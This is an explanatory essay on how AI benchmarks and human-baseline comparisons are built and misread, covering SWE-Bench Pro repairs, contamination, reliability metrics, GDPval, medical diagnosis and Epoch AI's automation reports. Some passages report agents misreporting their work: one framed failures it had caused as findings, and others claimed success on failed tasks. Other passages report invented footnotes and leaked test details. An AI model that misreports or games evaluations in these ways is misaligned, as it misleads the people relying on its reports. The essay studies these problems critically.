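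*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to repair a benchmark thoroughly. The benchmark asks agents to make substantial changes to real software. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on its 731 tasks, repairing 391 and discarding 89. Some of these 480 tasks had been giving wrong results, though many of the repairs only adjusted the grading files. In one task, the hidden test expected the name "Sample", while the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No agent had passed it before, but all five did once the instructions mentioned the naming rule. Other faults let wrong solutions pass. An agent could pass one of the discarded tasks with a function that always returned "false".

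A second engineer who hadn't seen the original checked each repaired instruction by solving the task from the new text alone. The best system solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks and failed four, so even five faulty tasks would have outnumbered its real failures. Auditing is getting cheaper. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit 50 bioinformatics tasks for under $15.

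### One model, several scores

Even a sound test can give the same model different scores, depending on how it is run. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI stops a model after a million tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives no credit if it hasn't submitted an answer. Many models also have a setting for how long they reason. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on elementary questions at several such settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 79.3% right at low effort and 91.7% at maximum effort, so its top score overstates how well it does at low effort. Gemini 4 Neon got about 97% at both.

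The scaffold around a model can affect its score more than the choice of model does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where the same model was tested in different scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard scaffold. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another.

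Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model. They say they would be wrong if an experiment varied both and found that the model made the bigger difference.

Dan and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind, with three models in three scaffolds on all 642 repaired tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in success, differences between models for 2.7% and differences between scaffolds for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. This is evidence against the stronger version of the claim, but it isn't conclusive, because most of the scores were above 95%, which leaves little room for a scaffold to help. The score of the weakest model, Inkling, also moved by up to 7.5 points between scaffolds. The other two models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, were about a point apart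 on average. Kimi K3 was ahead in two scaffolds, and GLM-5.3 was ahead in the third by a small margin, well within the noise.

Scaffolds may also change which model comes first on some tests but not on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely scaffolds agree in their rankings of the same models. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate is very uncertain. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which absolute scores did not transfer well between scaffolds, but the order of the models stayed stable.

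Small experiments can exaggerate how much the scaffold affects the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 customer-service tasks with its best scaffold and 6 with its worst. But chance alone could shift a result by about two tasks, so it probably explains some of that gap.

A score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a system's best performance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. The lower score underestimates what the model could do, but a firm would need similar effort to reach the higher one. The most useful score for a firm choosing a product is one from the scaffold and settings it will use. Claims about the model itself should rest on evidence from several scaffolds.

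### Has the model seen the test?

Contamination is harder to measure because outsiders usually can't inspect the company's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchleaking", in which test items enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", in which developers train towards a benchmark without using its items. They might, for example, generate similar questions or guess what the grader rewards. Both practices can raise scores more than ability, but a search for copied items will only detect benchleaking.

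Even that search is unreliable, because *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that it misses paraphrased items, which still inflate scores. A model can also memorise an item without using it. Evaluators have therefore looked for signs in the model's behaviour. The questions in a benchmark could appear in any order, so a model that assigns the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one has probably seen the file. This statistical test works, but it misses items that the model saw individually or in paraphrase.

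Another method is to remove a wrong option from a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. The exact wording of a wrong option doesn't follow from the question, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen the question before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three reproduced the missing option much less often for newly generated questions than for those from existing benchmarks.

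The clearest evidence of leakage comes from models that reproduce the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined four public base models, which developers haven't yet tuned to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the next test questions in order, with their answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, it even copied the typo "examble". An item counted as leaked only if the model's output matched both the full question and the reference answer. By that rule, 96% of HumanEval had leaked into this model, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

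The researchers then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, and its HumanEval score drops from 100% to under 4%. The adjusted scores are deliberately harsh, since a model may well be able to solve a problem it has also memorised, so ERNIE's real ability is presumably somewhere in between. Even so, the original ranking doesn't show which of these models is better.

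An agent with internet access can look up solutions instead of memorising them. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of those tasks, about two thirds, but failed the rest, so copying had inflated its score.

Changing the tasks tests more directly whether a skill carries over. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment called MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks and updates the grading to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops could simply mean that the altered tasks are harder. Kimi's behaviour on another benchmark is stronger evidence that test details had leaked. One task asks for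 a harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it stated all four ranges that the hidden grading test checks. During ordinary attempts, it mentioned hidden requirements of this kind on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one.

Entirely new questions may not be enough either. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes questions that are new in content but follow a pattern so common in training that a model can skip the reasoning they are supposed to test. It recommends that testers choose harmless changes, such as new names, different numbers and irrelevant clauses, before they see any scores, and then report results on both the original and changed questions.

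*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) went further by testing several models on tasks unlike any ordinary text. The prompts described the rules of invented languages without giving an example of a correct answer. In one task, models had to write a story in a language built from letter pairs that are rare in English. A comparison prompt listed the same pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In the median GPT-4o story, rare pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs when the rules called for them and 0.2% when the prompt only listed them. The researchers also searched eight large training collections for 19 distinctive strings from their tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

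Models can therefore follow some rules that they couldn't have memorised, which is evidence that high scores aren't only recall. But the models did worse as the required forms became less familiar. One translation task used letters, and a harder one used mostly numbers and punctuation. On the harder task, the version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, where 1 is a match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and two other models scored zero. The harder task also had slightly more rules, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop. All these models are well behind current ones, and the study was only meant to show that such rule-following exists.

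Test makers can keep their questions private, as Epoch AI does with all but 12 FrontierMath problems, but readers then have to trust whoever holds the questions. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Right once or right every time

Suppose a system has probability p of solving a problem on any one try, and tries are independent. Then:

pass@1 = p

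pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 99.99%, while the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 66%. Pass@4 is relevant when someone can easily pick out the successful attempt, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. When each attempt goes straight to a customer, the relevant measure is pass^4.

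Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate these chances from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs are correct, and C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model gets five of six runs right on a problem. Any four of those runs must include a success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four runs avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 33%. Evaluators calculate these scores for each problem before averaging them, because averaging the success rates first would hide differences between problems. A model that always solves nine problems in ten and never solves the tenth has a pass@1 and a pass^4 of 90%. A model with a 90% chance on every problem has the same pass@1 but a pass^4 of 66%.

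Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, built their exam around this distinction. Its 544 prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that have different names, wording or layout. One prompt includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the system has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them.

The researchers began with widely shared examples of AI blunders, sorted them into 23 basic skills, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a failure look absurd. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries, so the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions. Four people then attempted each original question. The researchers dropped the question families whose original fewer than three people solved, then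 removed more after checking for ambiguity and wrong answers, which cut the number of families from 315 to 136.

They ran 18 models six times on every prompt. For the strictest measure, a model had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 answers in all. A selection of the results, at each model's highest tested effort, shows how quickly the scores separate:

| Model | One try | Four out of four on a prompt | All 16 in a family |
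|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five systems scored between 96% and 98% on one try, but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29 points behind on the strictest measure. Some of that gap came from refusals, which counted as failures and lowered Opus's score by 4.4 points.

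Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because nearly every model got at least one of the 16 answers right in nearly every family. This seems too generous, since a model can meet that standard by solving one prompt and always failing the next. GPT-6.2 Astra's results hardly change when it gets four tries instead of one, so nearly all of its errors came from a few prompts that it got wrong every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never solved and half from answers that varied between runs.

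The exam also doesn't show that people are more consistent than the best models, because nobody tested people on the variants or asked them to repeat a question. On the questions that survived, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the top models' score on one try. Someone with that chance of being right on each of four different prompts would get all four right about 68% of the time.

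On this benchmark, models and people found different things hard. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. On the original questions, the 18 models averaged 98% on mathematics and step-by-step procedures but 83% on vision. People, tested on a larger set of candidate questions, did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and procedures (76%). Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strictest score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

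### From one step to a whole job

Small error rates matter more in long jobs. Suppose an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and any error spoils the result. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting all 20 steps right in a 20-step job is 0.97^20, or about 54%.

Treating errors as independent is a strong assumption. If the top five models had an independent 97% chance of success on every try, they would have got all 16 answers in a family right about 61% of the time. They actually did so 85.8% of the time, because their errors were concentrated in particular prompts. Errors on different prompts within a family were close to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the strictest measure, compared with the 77.4% expected if prompts were independent. A calculation that assumes independence is therefore too pessimistic for a job that repeats the same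 step 20 times, but closer to the truth for one with 20 different steps.

Agents can also catch and fix their own errors. If an agent fixes half of its mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 3% to 1.5% and the chance of completing 20 steps rises to 74%. If it fixes nine in ten, the chance is 94%. A calculation that ignores self-correction can therefore be far from reality. For example, a system that solves 99.4% of the repaired software tasks would need to get each of 20 steps right 99.97% of the time if it never corrected anything. In the scaffold experiment by Dan and colleagues, agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. This is a correlation, and agents may be more likely to finish with a test when the work is already going well.

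Mistakes in software are unusually easy to detect. When a program crashes, it produces an error message, and the agent can try again. But an agent that misreads a chart and copies the wrong figure into a report gets no such signal, and it can complete every later step without an error. Some steps also can't be undone, such as sending that report to a client.

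## What does it mean to match human experts?

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same items. A system that got 40% on elementary questions would be close to useless, but 40% would have been excellent on the 56 difficult medical cases that Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) gave to 21 doctors in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The doctors got 19.9% right on average, and the best of them got 41%. A system that scored 30% would have beaten the average doctor but not the best one, so people could have used the same result to argue that it matched human experts or that it didn't.

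Comparing an AI system with the best doctor instead of the average one has its own problems. Each doctor completed only about 36 cases, so luck could greatly affect the top score. If all 21 doctors had a 20% chance of getting each case right, the luckiest would probably still get about a third of them right. The best of 21 volunteers may also be much less skilled than the best doctors in the profession.

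The answer also depends on who counts as an expert, and on the tools, time and pay they get.

### GDPval and the meaning of 50%

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with professionals on ordinary paid work. It covers 44 occupations, chosen as the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with at least four years' experience, and an average of 14, turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or design drawings, and the finished work that the professional produced. By the professionals' own estimates, the 220 tasks in the public set took them nearly seven hours each.

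To grade a task, another professional from the same occupation spends over an hour reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every public task and had three people grade each result, for 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

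The best model in 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%.

If there are no ties, a win rate of 50% means that graders preferred the model's work as often as the professional's. If ties count as successes, the score for an equally good model rises above 50%. For example, if graders called one comparison in ten a tie, that model would win 45% outright and score 55% with ties included. Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% includes ties, so the model fell short of equality by more than the 2.4 points between that score and 50%. On the other hand, the professional it was compared with on each task had written the task, and presumably knew the background better than any other professional would. That probably made the human work harder to beat.

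An average near 50% can also hide large differences between jobs. A model that won every comparison in 22 occupations and lost every one in the other 22 would score 50% without matching the professionals in any of them. The actual win rates varied widely between occupations. They were highest on tasks that took people under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Nor does a win rate show how badly a model loses. One model might lose because its slides look plain, and another because it invented a client's revenue figures. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate the work with which GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for work that was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis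 or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, this suggests that roughly 18 in every 100 pieces of its work were unfit for use, and nearly two of those were dangerous. Nobody rated the professionals' work in the same way, so there is no human figure to compare this with. (Tests with a fixed standard of acceptable work avoid this problem by judging each piece on its own.)

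Disagreement between graders also pulls win rates towards 50%. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better, and that each grader independently picks it with probability r. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.71

This gives r ≈ 0.82, so a model whose work was always worse would still win about 18% of its comparisons. But GPT-4o won only 12.5%, so graders are evidently more reliable when the difference is obvious. Still, some of the apparent closeness between models and professionals may come from graders who couldn't tell which work was better.

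GDPval also shows how much a claim about speed depends on what people do with the output. GPT-5 finished its tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals, but someone still has to check the result. If an expert reviews the model's work once and does the whole job again when it isn't good enough, then:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is its win rate and H is the time the expert takes to do the job alone. For GPT-5, the total is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, compared with 404 for the expert alone.

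| Model | Win rate | Speed advantage with no checking | Speed advantage with one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

With GPT-4o, the expert would have been better off working alone. The formula understates the benefit of using a model because it assumes that the expert redoes any work that loses, even when it was good enough to use. It also overstates the benefit by leaving out the harm from serious errors that the reviewer misses.

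The tasks in GDPval all came with full instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, so that the model had to work out where to find the data and how to present the result, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, on a firm's own software or on unwritten knowledge.

The models in the table are now well out of date. By August 2026, the highest score on the 220 public tasks was 79.9%, according to Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard. If that is a win rate from human graders, the best model now equals or beats the professional on about four tasks in five. But Mercor doesn't state how the score was graded, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts only 66% of the time, so it's risky to infer a trend by comparing this score with those in the table.

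### Twelve accountants and a perfect score

Mercor, which sells benchmarks and expert-made data to AI developers, hired 12 licensed US accountants to complete simplified versions of four tasks from its accounting benchmark (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). Each task required the accountant to close a company's books for the month by finding the right numbers in its working files, doing the calculations and delivering a table of results.

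The accountants, who worked without AI, averaged about 37%. Their scores on individual tasks ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under 10 minutes. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but dropped the idea because a model that already scores 100% leaves no room for improvement.

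Barton calls the participants junior accountants, though they averaged about five and a half years' experience. OpenAI required its GDPval experts to have four years, so the same person could count as a junior in one study and an expert in the other.

The accountants averaged 37% on tasks that Mercor's task writers had originally built to make models fail. The writers added requirements that were realistic but easy to miss, and these built on one another, so overlooking a single number could lose most of the marks. For example, an accountant who missed one unpaid invoice would get the month's expenses, profit and tax wrong and lose marks for each. A colleague checking the table might have found the cause in minutes, but the participants had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company. Their average therefore doesn't mean that accountants get most of a company's books wrong. The task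 writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%, so 37% was slightly better than they had predicted.

Twelve people is a small sample. Even if Mercor had chosen them at random from the whole profession, there would be a 54% chance that none of them came from its top 5%. Having only four tasks is arguably a bigger limitation. Twenty perfect attempts are good evidence that Claude Opus 5 can reliably do these four tasks, but much weaker evidence about a fifth task with a different kind of trap.

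Mercor estimated that each requirement met cost $10.35 with an accountant and $0.21 with Claude Opus 5, a ratio of 49 to 1. Part of that gap comes from the accountants' low scores, because the estimate divides their cost by only the requirements they met. If they had met every requirement in the same time, the ratio would have been about 18 to 1. That is still a large difference, although neither ratio includes the cost of checking the model's work.

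Mercor sells new tests, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that models have outgrown existing ones. But Barton is restrained about the result, writing that the tasks tested what models are best at, such as following detailed instructions and searching files, and that this evidence doesn't show accountants can be replaced. The evidence that models have improved is fairly convincing. Eighteen months before the study, the best models scored below the accountants' average on the same tasks.

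### Doctors, machines and simulated patients

In Mercor's study, the files contained all the facts. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft made doctors and AI systems decide which facts to look for. They took 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects them for difficulty and teaching value, and turned them into interactive exercises. Each starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and bleeding near a tonsil haven't improved with antibiotics. The doctor or AI system can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

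A language model with access to the full case file answers each request, revealing only what a real doctor would learn from that question or test. If someone orders a test that isn't in the file, the model makes up a plausible result, because an answer of "not available" would hint that the test was a wrong turn. Doctors checked 508 of these replies, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had given away the diagnosis. Another model marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. The pass mark is 4, which means that treatment would be largely the same as for the correct diagnosis. Doctors also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with this model on five.

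Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks the others' work for consistency. They debate until they agree on the next step. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts this step-by-step approach with existing medical models, which typically get all the symptoms and test results at once.

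*Science* published the latest results in October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors got 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system got 80% and doctors 47%.

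The two figures for doctors on the journal cases show how much test conditions can matter. In the 2025 version of the study, Nori and colleagues barred doctors from using search engines or any other outside source. They had a good reason, since the original cases are online and some search engines display AI-written answers. But doctors look things up all the time. The system was nearly four times as accurate as doctors without references and a little over twice as accurate as doctors with them.

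The choice of doctors matters too. Of the 21 in the 2025 study, 17 were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They were experts, with a median of 12 years' experience, but in practice a primary care doctor would refer a case like these to a specialist. The 2026 comparison also left out specialists and teams. Nori and colleagues ask whether it is fairer to compare such a system with a single doctor or a whole hospital team.

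If five doctors each had an independent 36% chance of reaching the right diagnosis, the chance that at least one of them would reach it would be 1 − 0.64^5, or roughly 89%, which is higher than the system's 83%. This estimate is too optimistic, because some cases are hard for everyone and the team would still have to recognise the right answer when one member suggested it. However, specialists would probably start well above 36% on cases in their own field. Nobody has yet tested whether the system would beat a good hospital team on the journal cases.

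The emergency cases are a better guide to everyday medicine, and the system was still 33 points ahead on them. Most of that lead seems to come from the underlying language models rather than the simulated panel. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on the journal cases with a short, simple prompt. The newer GPT-5.5 gained more from the panel on the journal cases, rising from 72% to almost 87%, but scored about 85% on the emergency cases with or without it.

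The simulation includes a part of diagnosis that exam questions leave out. The doctor or system starts with very little information, chooses what to ask, pays a simulated price for every test and decides when to stop. A system that ordered every possible scan would have run up a very large bill. Doctors in the 2025 study asked an average of 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests per case.

No patient takes part in the exercise, so doctors can't see how ill someone looks, and they get clear answers in clinical language from a model that has read the file. Real patients forget things and misdescribe their symptoms, and they may tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. Test results arrive immediately, so nobody gets worse while waiting for one. Every patient in the journal cases also had a condition worth publishing. A system that suspects a rare disease in everyone would not score any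 lower here, but in a clinic it would send healthy people for needless biopsies. The exercise ends at the diagnosis, so it can't show whether patients would do better.

Accounts of such studies often leave out these limits. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) described an earlier study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for doctors. A press release said the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praised the paper but called that sentence too optimistic. The task was to suggest possible diagnoses as a second opinion, and nobody had to make decisions in real time or manage a patient.

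Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors.

### When is a comparison fair?

These studies are useful because professionals and AI systems do the same task and the same grader marks both, so differences in the difficulty of the work can't explain the result. Ordinary work almost never allows such a comparison. Senior accountants get the messiest clients and specialists get the sickest patients, so their error rates can look worse than those of less able colleagues. The studies also measure how well people do the task, which readers would otherwise have to guess. Without the scores of Mercor's 12 accountants, many readers would have assumed that a licensed accountant scores close to 100% on such tasks, and would have taken a model's score of 60% as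 proof that it was far below professional standard.

The main objection is that the same conditions don't suit both sides equally. Language models are built to work with text chats and folders of files. A doctor in the same chat loses the physical examination and the chance to consult a colleague, and an accountant loses years of knowledge about a client, while the model loses nothing comparable. Motivation may differ as well. Doctors in the 2025 study had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each, even though the cases were chosen because they are hard. They could plausibly have done better with an hour per case and a bonus for each correct diagnosis.

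The conditions can also favour people, as they probably did in GDPval, where each professional had written the task. Researchers can test the objection by changing the conditions. References raised doctors' scores on the journal cases by 14 points, but a gap of 47 points remained. More time or better pay might close some of that gap, but probably not all of it for a generalist working alone. A team of specialists might close it. The medical and accounting studies are therefore good evidence that AI systems now beat individual professionals on some well-defined tasks, under conditions that suit the systems. Neither study tested a hospital or an accounting firm, so they are poor evidence that AI would beat one.

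To let readers judge this for themselves, a report of a human baseline should state at least:

- who the people were, how the researchers found them, and whether they normally do this kind of work
- how many people took part and how many items each of them attempted
- the spread of their scores as well as the average, and whether the headline compares the system with the average person, the best person or a team
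- which tools and references they could use, including AI, and whether they could ask a colleague
- how long they had, how long they actually took, and whether their pay depended on doing well
- whether the system got the same instructions and files, and how many attempts it had
- how the researchers chose the items, especially if they kept the ones that models or people had failed
- who or what did the grading, whether the graders could tell whose work they were marking, and how often they agreed
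- how serious the errors were on both sides
- who paid for the study and what they sell

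## Do AI systems produce work that professionals would accept?

Whether an AI system outperforms a person is a separate question from whether its work is usable. If an accountant makes errors that no employer would accept, a system can outscore the accountant and still make such errors itself. A system can also produce a design that a client would gladly pay for, even if an excellent designer's is better. Some evaluators therefore use a fixed standard and ask whether the person who requested the work would accept it.

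### A research group tests its own jobs

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three of his regular tasks, which he already knew how to judge, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article from survey data and revised it after about 40 comments, but Ho still thought it would be easier to start again. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, copied the main text of a finished article into a publishing system but made up the footnotes.

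A larger study followed in October. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the Epoch Automation Reports, in which Epoch AI tested six leading models on 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Epoch AI gave each model about the same context as a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. The model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff graded the results by hand against a rubric of what they would require from a colleague, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

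Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. According to Hong and colleagues, the work on every one of those tasks would have justified rejection or revision if an employee had submitted it.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models. It set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model can produce) so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This is worse than leaving the result out, because it would mislead a reader who trusted the report.

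When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic, it had many examples of Epoch AI's style, but it crammed so much information into one chart that the chart didn't communicate effectively. A human designer given the same task produced a clean, simple chart. In general, models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

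A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are nearly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record 174, so their index scores gave no reason to expect a 17-point gap.

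Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre, a lower standard than that for employees but still a useful one. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious weakness in an agent working alone, because it can't improve a draft if it can't recognise a better one.

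The studies are small, so the exact gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may be partly due to luck. With 11 tasks, changing two complete failures to complete successes would raise a model's average by 18 points. The graders were also judging whether a machine could do their own organisation's work, which may have made them stricter than an outside client.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove the tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will be ones that models fail. The studies are therefore good evidence that current models can't do these jobs to Epoch AI's standard, but they don't show that models can't do any of its work.

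### Why 65% of the requirements isn't 65% of the job

Hong and colleagues warn against reading a score of 65% as nearly two thirds of the way to automation, because models may be meeting the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours and has 20 requirements. Thirteen concern things like format, sources and arithmetic, and take three hours in total. The other seven concern what to investigate and what the results mean, and take seven hours. A model that meets only the 13 easier requirements scores 65%, but it has done only three hours of the work. The employee must also find out what is wrong with the report. If that takes two hours, the model has saved one hour out of ten.

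The average score can also rise a long way before a model finishes any tasks. As with the steps of a long job, the chance of getting everything right falls steeply when a task has 20 independent requirements:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are too extreme, but they show how one model could score 17 points higher than another without completing any more tasks. They also suggest that the last few points matter most. Raising the average score by just four points, from 95% to 99%, could more than double the number of tasks that need no repair.

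Some test makers give no credit for unfinished work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers tasks that span several business applications, and an agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every check. Zapier, which sells automation software, publishes the share of checks passed as a diagnostic but leaves it out of the headline score.

An incomplete result would be much more useful if the agent said what was missing. In one analysis that Zapier cites, the agent reported success in 72% of the tasks that Anthropic's Opus failed, 84% of those that GPT-5.4 failed and 91% of those that Google's Gemini failed. A person who receives such a report has to check everything, including the parts that are right. (GPT-5.4 is several releases old, and newer models may report their failures more accurately.)

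Partial work can still be useful. A researcher may benefit from a data analysis even if the conclusions drawn from it are wrong, as long as fixing the mistakes takes less time than starting again.

### Paid projects and invented ones

Epoch AI's tasks come from one small organisation with unusual work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of jobs, most of which a client had already paid for. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers from Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They collected 550 projects, added a few from other sources, and kept 240, including 3D models, architectural drawings, animated videos, music and data analysis.

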